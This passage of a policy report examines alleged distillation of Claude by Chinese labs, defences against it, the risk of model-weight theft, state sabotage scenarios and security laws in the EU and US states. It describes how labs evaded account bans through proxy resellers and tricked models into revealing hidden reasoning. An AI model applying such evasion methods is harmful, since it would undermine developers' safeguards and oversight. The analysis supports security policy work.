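The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February together used about 24,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks by seven Chinese labs since its February report. Reuters also named Xiaomi in a story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

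Anthropic says the labs mostly went through proxy services, which resell access to American models and spread the requests over many accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Labs also bought transcripts from resellers that had saved their customers' conversations, often without the customers' knowledge. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies' advisory describes a simpler way to save money, in which companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

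### Who has checked the evidence?

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns itself. It compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched request data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff.

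The MiniMax case seems the strongest, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the campaign's timing with the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model, but would be less likely to do so across many coordinated accounts.

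Anthropic has not published the account records, so outsiders cannot check its description. It also benefits from being believed. It supports strict controls on chip exports to China and argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for them. By June it was preparing for a stock-market listing, and The Next Web points out that cheaper imitations are a material risk for a company in that position. These interests don't make the claims false, and OpenAI's account of DeepSeek is consistent with Anthropic's, but OpenAI also benefits from being believed.

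The government's accusations are only partly independent of the companies' claims. The agencies may have used their own intelligence, but they may also have relied on some of the same data as the companies, since Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities. AP judged the September advisory more detailed than earlier American accusations. It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

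The claim about K3 and Fable is harder to assess. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distil. The Next Web reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June to comply with an American order that barred foreign nationals from using it, and had not restored it almost two weeks later. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left little time for a long distillation campaign.

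A short campaign would still have been possible, because developers can train a model on new answers late in the process. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a lab can also start copying a different model quickly. Anthropic said in its September report that one illicit distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This fits the White House's claim that someone distilled Fable, although Anthropic made Fable and is not an independent source. The evidence that Moonshot used Claude in general is stronger than the evidence that Fable played a large part in K3.

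Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that a significant share of K3's responses identified the model as Claude, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The LessWrong post, however, found no hidden Claude character in K3. The model did not write in Claude's voice by default, and prompting it to act as Claude did not change its style. The post suggests that any Claude material in the training data had blended into K3's own personality.

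These tests make it likely that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but they cannot show how the text got there or how much it improved the model. Moonshot could have collected it through fraudulent accounts, bought it from a reseller, or picked it up from conversations people posted online.

### What China and the companies replied

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. The ministry added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weak if a lab can redirect its queries within a day. The best open models, most of them Chinese, have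 also generally trailed the frontier by several months.

In September the ministry again called distillation a common practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been less confrontational in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

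The companies have said very little. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's June letter, Moonshot had not responded to the White House when NDTV published its story, and the four companies that AP contacted in September did not immediately reply. Their silence leaves the public without any account of how they use the outputs of American models, but it isn't an admission, particularly since they face possible sanctions.

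Western critics have accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

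### How much of a model's quality could it explain?

The three agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' AI development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of the companies' effort but not of how much their models improved. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

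Distillation at the reported volumes could not replace the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of general text. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, MiniMax would have collected about 26 billion tokens and the operators linked to Alibaba about 58 billion, or roughly 0.1% and 0.3% of a training set of 20 trillion tokens.

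The later stages of training need far less data. The Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples, and even the DeepSeek campaign, the smallest that Anthropic reported, was about 14 times as large. These stages also shape the skills that the campaigns allegedly targeted, such as coding and tool use. Z.ai's reported gains from post-training GLM-5.3 show how much a developer can achieve in these stages, but they do not show that distillation produced the gains.

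Distillation could therefore explain a good part of a model's skill at particular tasks, but probably not most of its overall quality. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the gain from a given campaign is hard to measure from outside. The most direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the American outputs and compare the results. Only the developers have the data for this, and the accused ones have no reason to publish it.

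Distillation may also be more useful for catching up with a leading developer than for overtaking it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' advances. A student model can outperform its teacher if its developer adds good methods and data of its own, but it is unlikely to do so by training on the teacher's answers alone.

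### Defences and their cost to honest users

Developers look for patterns across accounts because they can rarely tell a user's purpose from a single prompt. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic has built software that looks for this kind of repetition, attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, and accounts that act together.

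A limit on each account low enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked many ordinary customers. Nearly 29 million exchanges over nearly 25,000 accounts come to about 1,160 each, or 13 a day if every account was active for three months, and many programmers send more than that.

Detection software also flags honest users by mistake, and when nearly all users are honest, these mistakes can outnumber the correct flags. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the software catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. Among a million accounts, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. A developer that automatically banned every flagged account would lose many honest customers. Investigating each account would take staff and time, and distillers could keep collecting answers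 in the meantime. Businesses that run the same prompt over thousands of documents would probably be wrongly flagged most often, because their traffic looks most like distillation.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to create. Anthropic has tightened them for its student, security research and start-up programmes because fraudsters exploited those most often. Honest applicants now face more checks as well, and the small organisations the programmes were meant to help may find them hardest to pass. The checks do not stop someone using a customer's stolen password or access key.

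Developers can withhold the most useful training material by showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or just the answer. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking the full working or seeing where a long calculation went wrong. It encourages distillers to trick the model into revealing its reasoning, and Anthropic says labs have responded to each improvement with new techniques.

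Sharing information helps developers recognise a copying campaign that moves from one company to another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data about copying attempts in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. That month, the White House promised to share intelligence with American labs about foreign distillation campaigns. Cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust problems, and Anthropic has asked the government to clarify what the law allows. If one company wrongly flags an honest customer, sharing that information could also lead the others to treat the customer as a suspect.

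These measures cannot recover answers that have already left the developer's servers. They also do little about transcripts sold by resellers, because those conversations may come from ordinary customers asking ordinary questions. On present evidence, the defences make distillation slower and more expensive but have not stopped it. Anthropic reported the largest campaign against its models four months after announcing stronger defences.

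### Why the weights are still worth guarding

Distillation reduces what a developer would lose if its weights were stolen, because rivals may already have some of what a thief would take. In the earlier worked example, a theft would cost the developer $8 billion, and a $2 billion security programme cut the risk by 15 percentage points, which was worth $1.2 billion to the developer. If distillation had already cost the developer a quarter of the business it would lose in a theft, the loss from theft would fall to $6 billion and the benefit of the programme to $900 million. The developer would then have even less commercial reason to pay for the programme.

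The programme would still be worth its cost if harm to others were included. If that harm stayed at $30 billion, the total benefit would be 15% of $36 billion, or $5.4 billion. Even if openly published distilled models already let criminals do half of that harm, the total benefit would be about $3.2 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the full model immediately, while distillation takes more training and produces only an approximation. Distillation also requires being able to query the model, so an outsider with a customer account cannot use it to copy a developer's unreleased models. Limits on access can fail too, as they did when contractors got into Mythos Preview in April. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use or a few trusted customers, protecting those models' weights becomes more valuable, even as distillation reduces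 the value of protecting the weights of models on general sale.

Someone who stole a model's weights could also distill the model much more effectively. Running it on their own machines, they would see the probability of every token and all the hidden reasoning, and could ask unlimited questions without an account that the developer could ban. Identity checks, traffic monitoring and hiding the reasoning protect a model from distillation only while the developer controls every copy of the weights.

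## What follows when similar models are unequally protected

A thief who wants a frontier model's abilities needs only one copy of the weights of that model or of any model about as good. However well one developer guards its model, the thief may therefore get the same abilities from a competitor with weaker defences. How much this matters depends mainly on how far behind the competitor's model is and on who the thief is.

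### One copy is enough

Suppose Developers A and B have equally capable models, but each year A has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen and B has a 30% chance. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable estimate for any real developer. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither model is stolen in a given year is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%, so the chance of at least one theft is 33.5%.

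| Change | A's yearly risk | B's yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 30% | 33.5% |
| A halves its risk | 2.5% | 30% | 31.75% |
| A removes its risk completely | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| B halves its risk | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |
| B matches A | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

Halving B's risk lowers the total by 14.25 percentage points, about eight times as much as halving A's, mostly because B has more risk to remove.

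Improving B's security is probably cheaper as well. A developer as exposed as B probably lacks ordinary measures, while A already has them and would need the special hardware and isolated networks of the upper security levels. But A controls only its own spending, so a company that takes security seriously may spend a great deal on improvements that reduce the total risk least.

The total also grows with the number of developers. Ten developers that each had A's 5% risk would together face a 40% chance of at least one theft a year.

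A thief also needs chips to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on countries that depend on foreign AI, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. It cites a letter arguing that most people will therefore use models of this size through cloud companies, which can check who their customers are and keep logs. This limits what an amateur can do with a stolen file. A state or a rich criminal group could get the chips and then sell access to people without them.

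### When one attacker targets both developers

The same intelligence service may try to steal from both A and B, so their yearly risks of 5% and 30% may not be independent. Suppose any attack good enough to succeed against A would also succeed against B, so that A loses its weights only in years when B does too. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 30%, the same as B's risk. Halving A's risk would not change this, while halving B's would cut it to 15%. If the two thefts never happened in the same year, the chance would be 35%. The total must lie between 30% and 35%, so the starting estimate does not depend much on whether the risks are independent.

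Attackers who change targets can make more difference. If B halved its risk but some of its attackers turned to A, raising A's risk to 8%, the combined risk would be 21.8% instead of 19.25%. That is still far below the original 33.5%, but A would be worse off. If B became harder to steal from than A, an attacker free to choose would start with A.

Developers that share suppliers also share some security risks. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. They stole billing information and credentials for other systems, Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, says the attackers also reached datasets and partly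 built AI models in some cases. Later that month, intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through the cloud company that hosted them. A customer could therefore lose data through its supplier's supplier, however good its own defences were. Neither report says that anyone took a frontier model, but OpenAI and Anthropic also share suppliers, including Slack, as thezvi points out.

Suppose A's existing 5% risk and B's existing 30% risk both included a 3% chance each year that a flaw at a shared supplier would expose them both. The chance of at least one theft would be 31.4%. Repairing the flaw would lower it to 29.3%, a slightly larger reduction than A achieves in the table by halving its entire risk.

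### What a six-month lag changes

If B reaches the capability six months after A, only A has a model with that capability to steal during those six months, and the chance of a theft in that period is about 2.5%. If B's 30% yearly risk is spread evenly over time, its risk for the second half of the year is 16.3%. The chance of at least one theft in the first year is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.837, or 20.5%. In the second year it rises to 33.5%.

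Even with this lag, B's security matters more over the first year as a whole. Halving A's risk lowers the total risk from 20.5% to 18.4%, while halving B's lowers it to 12.4%. With these figures, halving A's risk would reduce the first-year total more only if B were more than about ten months behind.

If B publishes its weights as soon as it reaches the capability, A's security can delay outsiders' access by at most six months. That delay is realistic, since the best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to seven months. The average gain from better security is much smaller. Cutting A's yearly risk of theft from 30% to 5% would lengthen outsiders' average wait from 5.5 months to 5.9, a difference of about 13 days.

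That average is small because most developers with a 30% yearly risk would get through six months without a theft anyway. A reduces its chance of an early theft from 16.3% to 2.5%. A thief who succeeded early would typically have the model about three months before everyone else. Whether preventing this is worth the cost depends on how much harm the thief could do in three months.

The useful delay may also be shorter than the measured lag. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could make it do after further training. More people can alter a published model, and its developer no longer controls where it runs. A capability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be dangerous in an open one. If B published a slightly weaker model in month four, outsiders might be able to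 do as much harm with it as A's customers could with A's better but supervised model.

### What a delay can buy

A delay is most useful when defenders can use the new capability to repair weaknesses before attackers get it, and software is the best example. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic says repairing the flaws is now slower than finding them.

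Suppose software had 10,000 flaws and its makers repaired 1,500 a month. After two months, 7,000 would remain for an attacker with a similar model to find, and after six months, 1,000. Each repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study a published repair to work out how to exploit machines that do not have it yet.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* distinguishes preventing a break-in from limiting how long it lasts. A hospital benefits from both, because a quick repair can shut an intruder out before the damage spreads. For a developer guarding its model weights, a quick repair helps only if it comes before the intruder has copied the weights.

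Governments and companies could also use the time to study how to control the model, prepare for attacks or negotiate limits with rivals. But a delay is worth little in several cases:

- **Nobody uses it.** If A keeps the capability secret, defenders may learn about it only when B publishes.
- **The weakness takes too long to repair.** Hospitals cannot replace all their old equipment in six months, and vaccines against a new disease may take longer.
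- **An attacker already has a copy.** A's customers would be repairing their software on the assumption that they had six months, when a foreign intelligence service was already using the stolen model.

Using the delay well can also conflict with guarding the model. The Next Web points out that if the United States restricts access to protect its models, its allies get defensive tools more slowly. A developer can let partners use a model without giving them the weights, but each account is another way for someone to misuse the model.

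### A lead that can be stolen

For governments, a theft could change which country leads, and its timing may matter more than the number of thefts. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear in *Situational Awareness* is that China steals a model able to automate AI research just before the model sets off a rapid series of improvements. China could then start automating its own research, even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose the time it had hoped to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks stealing GPT-4, by contrast, would have done China little good.

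China would still need enough chips to use what it stole. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build larger data centres than the United States, in which case an equally good model could be enough for it to win.

A leader with weak security also has less reason to be cautious. If it paused for six months, it would have a 16.3% chance of having its model stolen at B's yearly risk of 30%, compared with 2.5% at A's risk. The leader also might not know about the theft. In the role-playing games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, players who had neglected security often found out only near the end that secret thefts might have made their lead worthless.

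Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival can remove much of a lead with less ambitious operations than stealing the weights. They expect AI to change how much skill a theft requires, but say it is unknown whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A government therefore cannot safely assume that today's lead will be as easy or as hard to protect in two years as it is now.

If a follower has weak security, the leading country would gain little capability by stealing the follower's model, though it could learn how far behind the follower was. Criminals and smaller states would gain far more, because that model might be the best one they could get. They could also use it against the follower's own country.

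Each rival therefore has some interest in the other's security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for cooperation on guarding AI chips, noting that the United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. The same reasoning applies to model weights. They also think that publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because a superpower would probably keep its stolen copy from terrorists, whereas published weights cannot be withdrawn.

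### Spying and sabotage between states

A government that fears a rival's AI project may try to damage the project as well as copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

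1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Stealing weights or secretly spoiling training runs.
3. Openly attacking data centres or power plants over computer networks.
4. Bombing data centres or their power plants.
5. Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar standoff and notes that threats alone might be enough to make countries avoid provocative projects.

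MAIM depends on each side remaining vulnerable, so it conflicts with the case for very strong security. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting AI projects against the most capable states is implausible. Such protection would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and a rival might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. They compare it to missile defences during the Cold War, which the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972 because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to strike first.

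This argument is strongest when only one country improves its security. That country could sabotage its rival's projects with less fear of being sabotaged in return. The rival could no longer see what was happening inside the protected project and might assume the worst. If it had also lost the ability to interfere secretly, it would have to accept the risk or attack openly.

Protecting weights from theft does not protect a project from sabotage. A limit on outgoing data can stop a thief from removing a large file, but it does not stop a saboteur from tampering with incoming training data, and network security cannot protect a power station from a missile. A country could make its weights much harder to steal and still have reason to fear retaliation. Leaving the weights exposed to preserve the standoff would also make them easier for criminals to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this,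 and want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who would leak a model on principle.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security, but not among the ten most cost-effective. Such a strategy would threaten a thief with consequences, whereas under MAIM countries would tolerate some vulnerability. The threat works only if the victim discovers the theft and can identify the thief, but many thefts by states go undetected for years.

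### Why agreements may need weight security that others can check

An agreement on how countries may use an existing model can fail because of a single stray copy. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use their best models to automate AI research, and let inspectors monitor the data centres where those models ran. The inspectors might confirm that no declared machine was being used for this purpose, but they would learn nothing about a copy running elsewhere.

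Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. They warn that strong weight security may be the only chance to monitor every running copy. Because such security could take many years to achieve, they want work on it to begin long before an agreement needs it.

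The other country must also be able to check the security. Otherwise a government could secretly move a copy to a hidden data centre and, if anyone found it, claim it was stolen. Poor security would make this excuse believable. Scher and Thiergart therefore ask for security that another party can verify, including protection against insiders. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists weight security that countries implement and verify, along with protection for algorithmic insights. It suggests developing models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked copy harder to use.

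Letting a rival inspect a data centre's defences may weaken them, because the inspector learns what a thief would have to overcome to steal the model weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI companies have a great deal of sensitive information that inspections could leak.

Some checks would reveal less than others. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the data needed to join a large training run elsewhere. It would also slow a thief trying to copy the weights, and inspectors could check it without reading any code. Where inspectors do need to see code, Scher and Thiergart suggest they could live on site with limited contact with home, since the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years. Most of the methods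 Scher and Thiergart survey still need years of development.

Some agreements depend less on weight security. Countries could verify a limit on large new training runs mainly by counting chips and checking how developers used them. Model theft would not prevent those checks, but it would weaken the agreement, because the thief could improve the stolen model without a large training run. Under either kind of agreement, developers would have to keep their weights secret but reveal what their models can do, because hidden progress makes cheating more attractive, as Fudenberg and Koh found.

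Current talks between the United States and China are much less ambitious. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report security incidents to the government, and that several agencies share responsibility for AI in China. If someone stole a model, the government of the country where it happened might not know enough to warn the other.

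### The leader or the weakest holder?

In some situations only the leading developer's security matters, while in others the outcome depends on whichever holder of a similar model has the weakest security.

| Situation | Whose security matters most |
|---|---|
| A rival state wants to catch up with the leader | The leader's, because a follower's weaker model would not be enough |
| A criminal wants a capability that several developers have | The weakest holder's |
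| No follower has the capability yet | The leader's |
| A follower has published a comparable model | Nobody's, as far as that capability is concerned |
| An agreement restricts the use of existing closed models | Every holder's, because one stray copy can break it |

Scher and Thiergart describe the conditions that most favour the first view. If export controls on chips and very strong weight security preserved the American lead, the United States could control frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while, and might not need an international agreement. This works only if no other country can reach the frontier independently. Good American security would not stop a Chinese developer from training a comparable model six months later and then publishing its weights or having them stolen.

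The first view could still be right if a short lead were enough to change the world permanently. If a model can automate AI research and produce a decisive advantage within six months, what happens to the follower's copy after that may hardly matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach AGI would stay far enough ahead to dominate, but they accept that very rapid AI progress could produce such an advantage.

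For most criminal misuse, the second view is more convincing. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. Once several developers have such a model, the criminal can look for the least protected one or wait until somebody publishes one.

Usually, one leading developer has a new capability first and others match it later. While only the leader has it, it can be stolen only from the leader. Once followers catch up, the security of the least protected follower matters more, though the leader may by then have a newer model that nobody else can match. Unreleased models could make the leader's time as sole holder longer than comparisons of public models suggest. The leader has to prepare its defences before it has the capability, because strong security takes longer to build than the few months for which it may be the only holder.

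## Policies for raising the weakest protection

The cheapest way to make model theft less likely is usually to improve security at the least protected developer, but the governments with the most detailed rules often have no authority over that developer. American and European laws apply mainly to companies that already protect their models comparatively well.

A security law can substantially reduce the risk of model theft even if it doesn't cover the developer with the weakest protection. As a hypothetical example, suppose five covered developers each face a 10% yearly risk of theft, and a sixth that isn't covered faces 30%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 58.7%. Halving the risk at the five covered developers lowers it to 45.8%, slightly better than the 46.9% that would result from reducing the sixth developer's risk to 10%.

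### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to give those models adequate cybersecurity. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply.

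The code covers weight theft explicitly but gives much less attention to algorithmic insights. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and background checks on people who could reach them. If someone copies the weights, the signatory must tell the Commission's AI Office within five days of finding out, even if nobody has been hurt.

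The law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, exceed the European threshold. A Chinese developer that sells access to such a model in Europe therefore has a legal duty to protect it. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, but a company that does not sign must still meet the law in some other way. The law does not cover a model that a company trains in Hangzhou and never offers in Europe, even though that model may be just as useful to a thief.

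The code also exempts some models from its security commitment, and this exemption matters more as open-weight models improve. A signatory need not apply the commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. The exemption is sensible in principle, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But the code compares capabilities in general terms, and a model that is worse than Kimi K3 overall can still be better at one dangerous task. The exemption also gives a developer that finds security expensive a reason to publish its weights instead of protecting them.

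Signatories report their measures to the AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the rules in August 2026 and can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's information requests of 2026 can reveal more than published policies do, because a company can be fined for misleading answers as well as for weak protection. But a request for documents only checks what is written down, and the Commission would learn more from a break-in test or from the number of people who can read the raw weights.

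### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The law sets no minimum level of protection. A company that promised SL2 and delivered it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached SL3 could be fined. Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise less, in addition to the competitive reasons that already led Anthropic to narrow its commitments. They may also black out details to protect their security, so the public cannot easily judge whether they have kept a promise. Employees may be the best check on compliance, since they can see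 whether the access lists and approval procedures exist, and the law protects those who report violations.

SB 53 is weaker on reporting thefts. A developer must report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the company would have no duty under this provision to tell anyone. If criminals used a stolen model to disable a hospital and a patient died, the company would have 15 days to report the theft, but it might never find out that the attackers had used its model.

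SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached that figure by October 2026, so the law had little practical effect on Chinese developers, whatever their sales in California. Companies must publish a framework only if their annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train a frontier model without publishing a framework, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

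New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million. A developer that meets California's requirements will have little more to do to secure its model weights, and the Act leaves much the same gaps for small firms and Chinese developers.

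Unlike SB 53, an Illinois law requires audits, which can expose a company that has written a good policy and ignored it. How much an audit helps against theft depends on what the auditor does. An auditor who checks that the company followed its own procedures would pass a weak policy carried out faithfully. Trying to copy the weights would reveal weaknesses that nobody had written down. A state also has little power over a foreign company with no business or assets there, so the Illinois law is unlikely to give auditors access to a training cluster in Beijing.

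### What minimum rules cost small developers

Security has large fixed costs, so a uniform rule burdens small companies most. If an SL3 programme cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of revenue at a developer with $20 billion in sales and 25% at one with $200 million. Large developers could support a strict rule partly because it would remove competitors.

Exempting small firms from security rules spares them the expense but leaves some of the weakest protection in place. Thieves care about what a model can do, and a company with 50 employees can hold a dangerous one. The EU's threshold, which is based on training compute, is therefore better suited to preventing theft than California's revenue test, although compute is only a rough guide to capability. A small firm below the threshold with an ordinary model would have no extra duties. A small firm above it would need help paying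 for security, or would have to rent space from a company that already had it. Renting would probably give the large cloud companies even more control over who can train a frontier model.

### Help from governments

Governments can also make protection cheaper. The agenda by Gekker and colleagues recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with developers, adapt personnel vetting to AI companies, and invest in measures that no single company can justify commercially. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked sharing threat and incident information second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked public-private security partnerships sixth for importance.

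Threat intelligence is the cheapest of these forms of help. An agency that knows a foreign intelligence service has broken into a supplier can warn the supplier's customers, who would be unlikely to discover the breach themselves. But a company needs cleared staff to receive classified warnings and engineers with time to act on them, so the best-protected developers are likely to benefit first. Agencies may also hold back a warning to avoid revealing how they got the information.

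Vetting guards against theft by or through staff, but the amount of work lost to it depends on how many people need it. If a developer hired 200 researchers and each had to wait six months for clearance, it would lose 100 researcher-years of work. If only 20 of them needed access to weights or the most sensitive methods, and the others could start at once, it would lose 10. Developers that have already reduced the number of people with access therefore lose much less work to vetting.

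Vetting causes problems besides delay. Governments tend to find it easier to check people who have lived in the country for a long time, and American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. Some of them would move to a competitor or another country rather than let officials examine their families and finances, and the company would lose their know-how. China's travel restrictions may create the same problem. Vetting can also make people less willing to discuss their work with outsiders, including safety researchers who might notice a mistake.

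Secure data centres need more money, and the earlier worked example gives a case for public funding. The security programme cost $2 billion and was worth $1.2 billion to the developer and $5.7 billion to everyone. A grant of slightly more than $800 million would therefore make the programme worthwhile for the developer. The grant would be wasted on a company that was going to pay anyway, and a company that expected grants might delay its own spending. A government could reduce both problems by paying only after testers had tried and failed to break in.

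Several developers could share a secure site, which would spread the cost and help smaller firms. But a flaw in the site would expose all of them, and the government would have to decide who got space. A company with defence contracts would be an obvious candidate, but a start-up with a capable model and weak defences might need the space more.

American policy on data centres has had aims other than model security. In November 2026 Trump said that the United States would not let its companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a ban would reduce the number of foreign sites that hold American model weights, and so reduce the danger from foreign technicians and governments. It would not make servers in the United States more secure, and the announcement included no security standard.

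The SL5 Task Force is working on designs for protection against the most capable states, which is the most difficult part of the problem. Its work is valuable mainly because it starts before developers need it. The task force cannot make a company adopt its designs, and work on the top level does little directly for a developer that has not yet reached SL2. Some of this work could still help developers at lower levels. Gekker and colleagues list chips that keep weights encrypted while they run, and tamper-proof modules to hold them, among their ten most important priorities. If these became standard products, a small firm could buy protection that it could not develop itself.

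### Restricting foreign users and exports

In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 to comply, and the government later eased the order. It was the most drastic US measure of the year on access to a model, but it had little to do with protecting the weights from theft. A hacker can steal weights from a server without having an account, and an employee who sells them may well be American.

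The order could have made distillation harder, but Chinese labs had already been getting around Anthropic's own ban on customers in China. A rule based on nationality applies equally to a hospital's security team in Germany and an intelligence officer in Beijing, though only the security team is likely to obey it. The order probably harmed allies more than determined distillers, particularly as organisations abroad had been using Mythos to find flaws in their software.

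An earlier American rule, the Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, would have required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and set security conditions for some of the foreign data centres that would receive advanced chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

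The American rule was better designed to prevent theft than China's draft export catalogue, which has the same compute threshold but no known security conditions for foreign sites. The American rule would have encouraged companies to keep fewer copies abroad and to store them in better-protected buildings. However, it would not have applied to developers that kept their weights in the United States, even if they guarded them badly. Officials would also have learned about an unlicensed transfer only if the company or an informer told them.

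### Penalties for distillation

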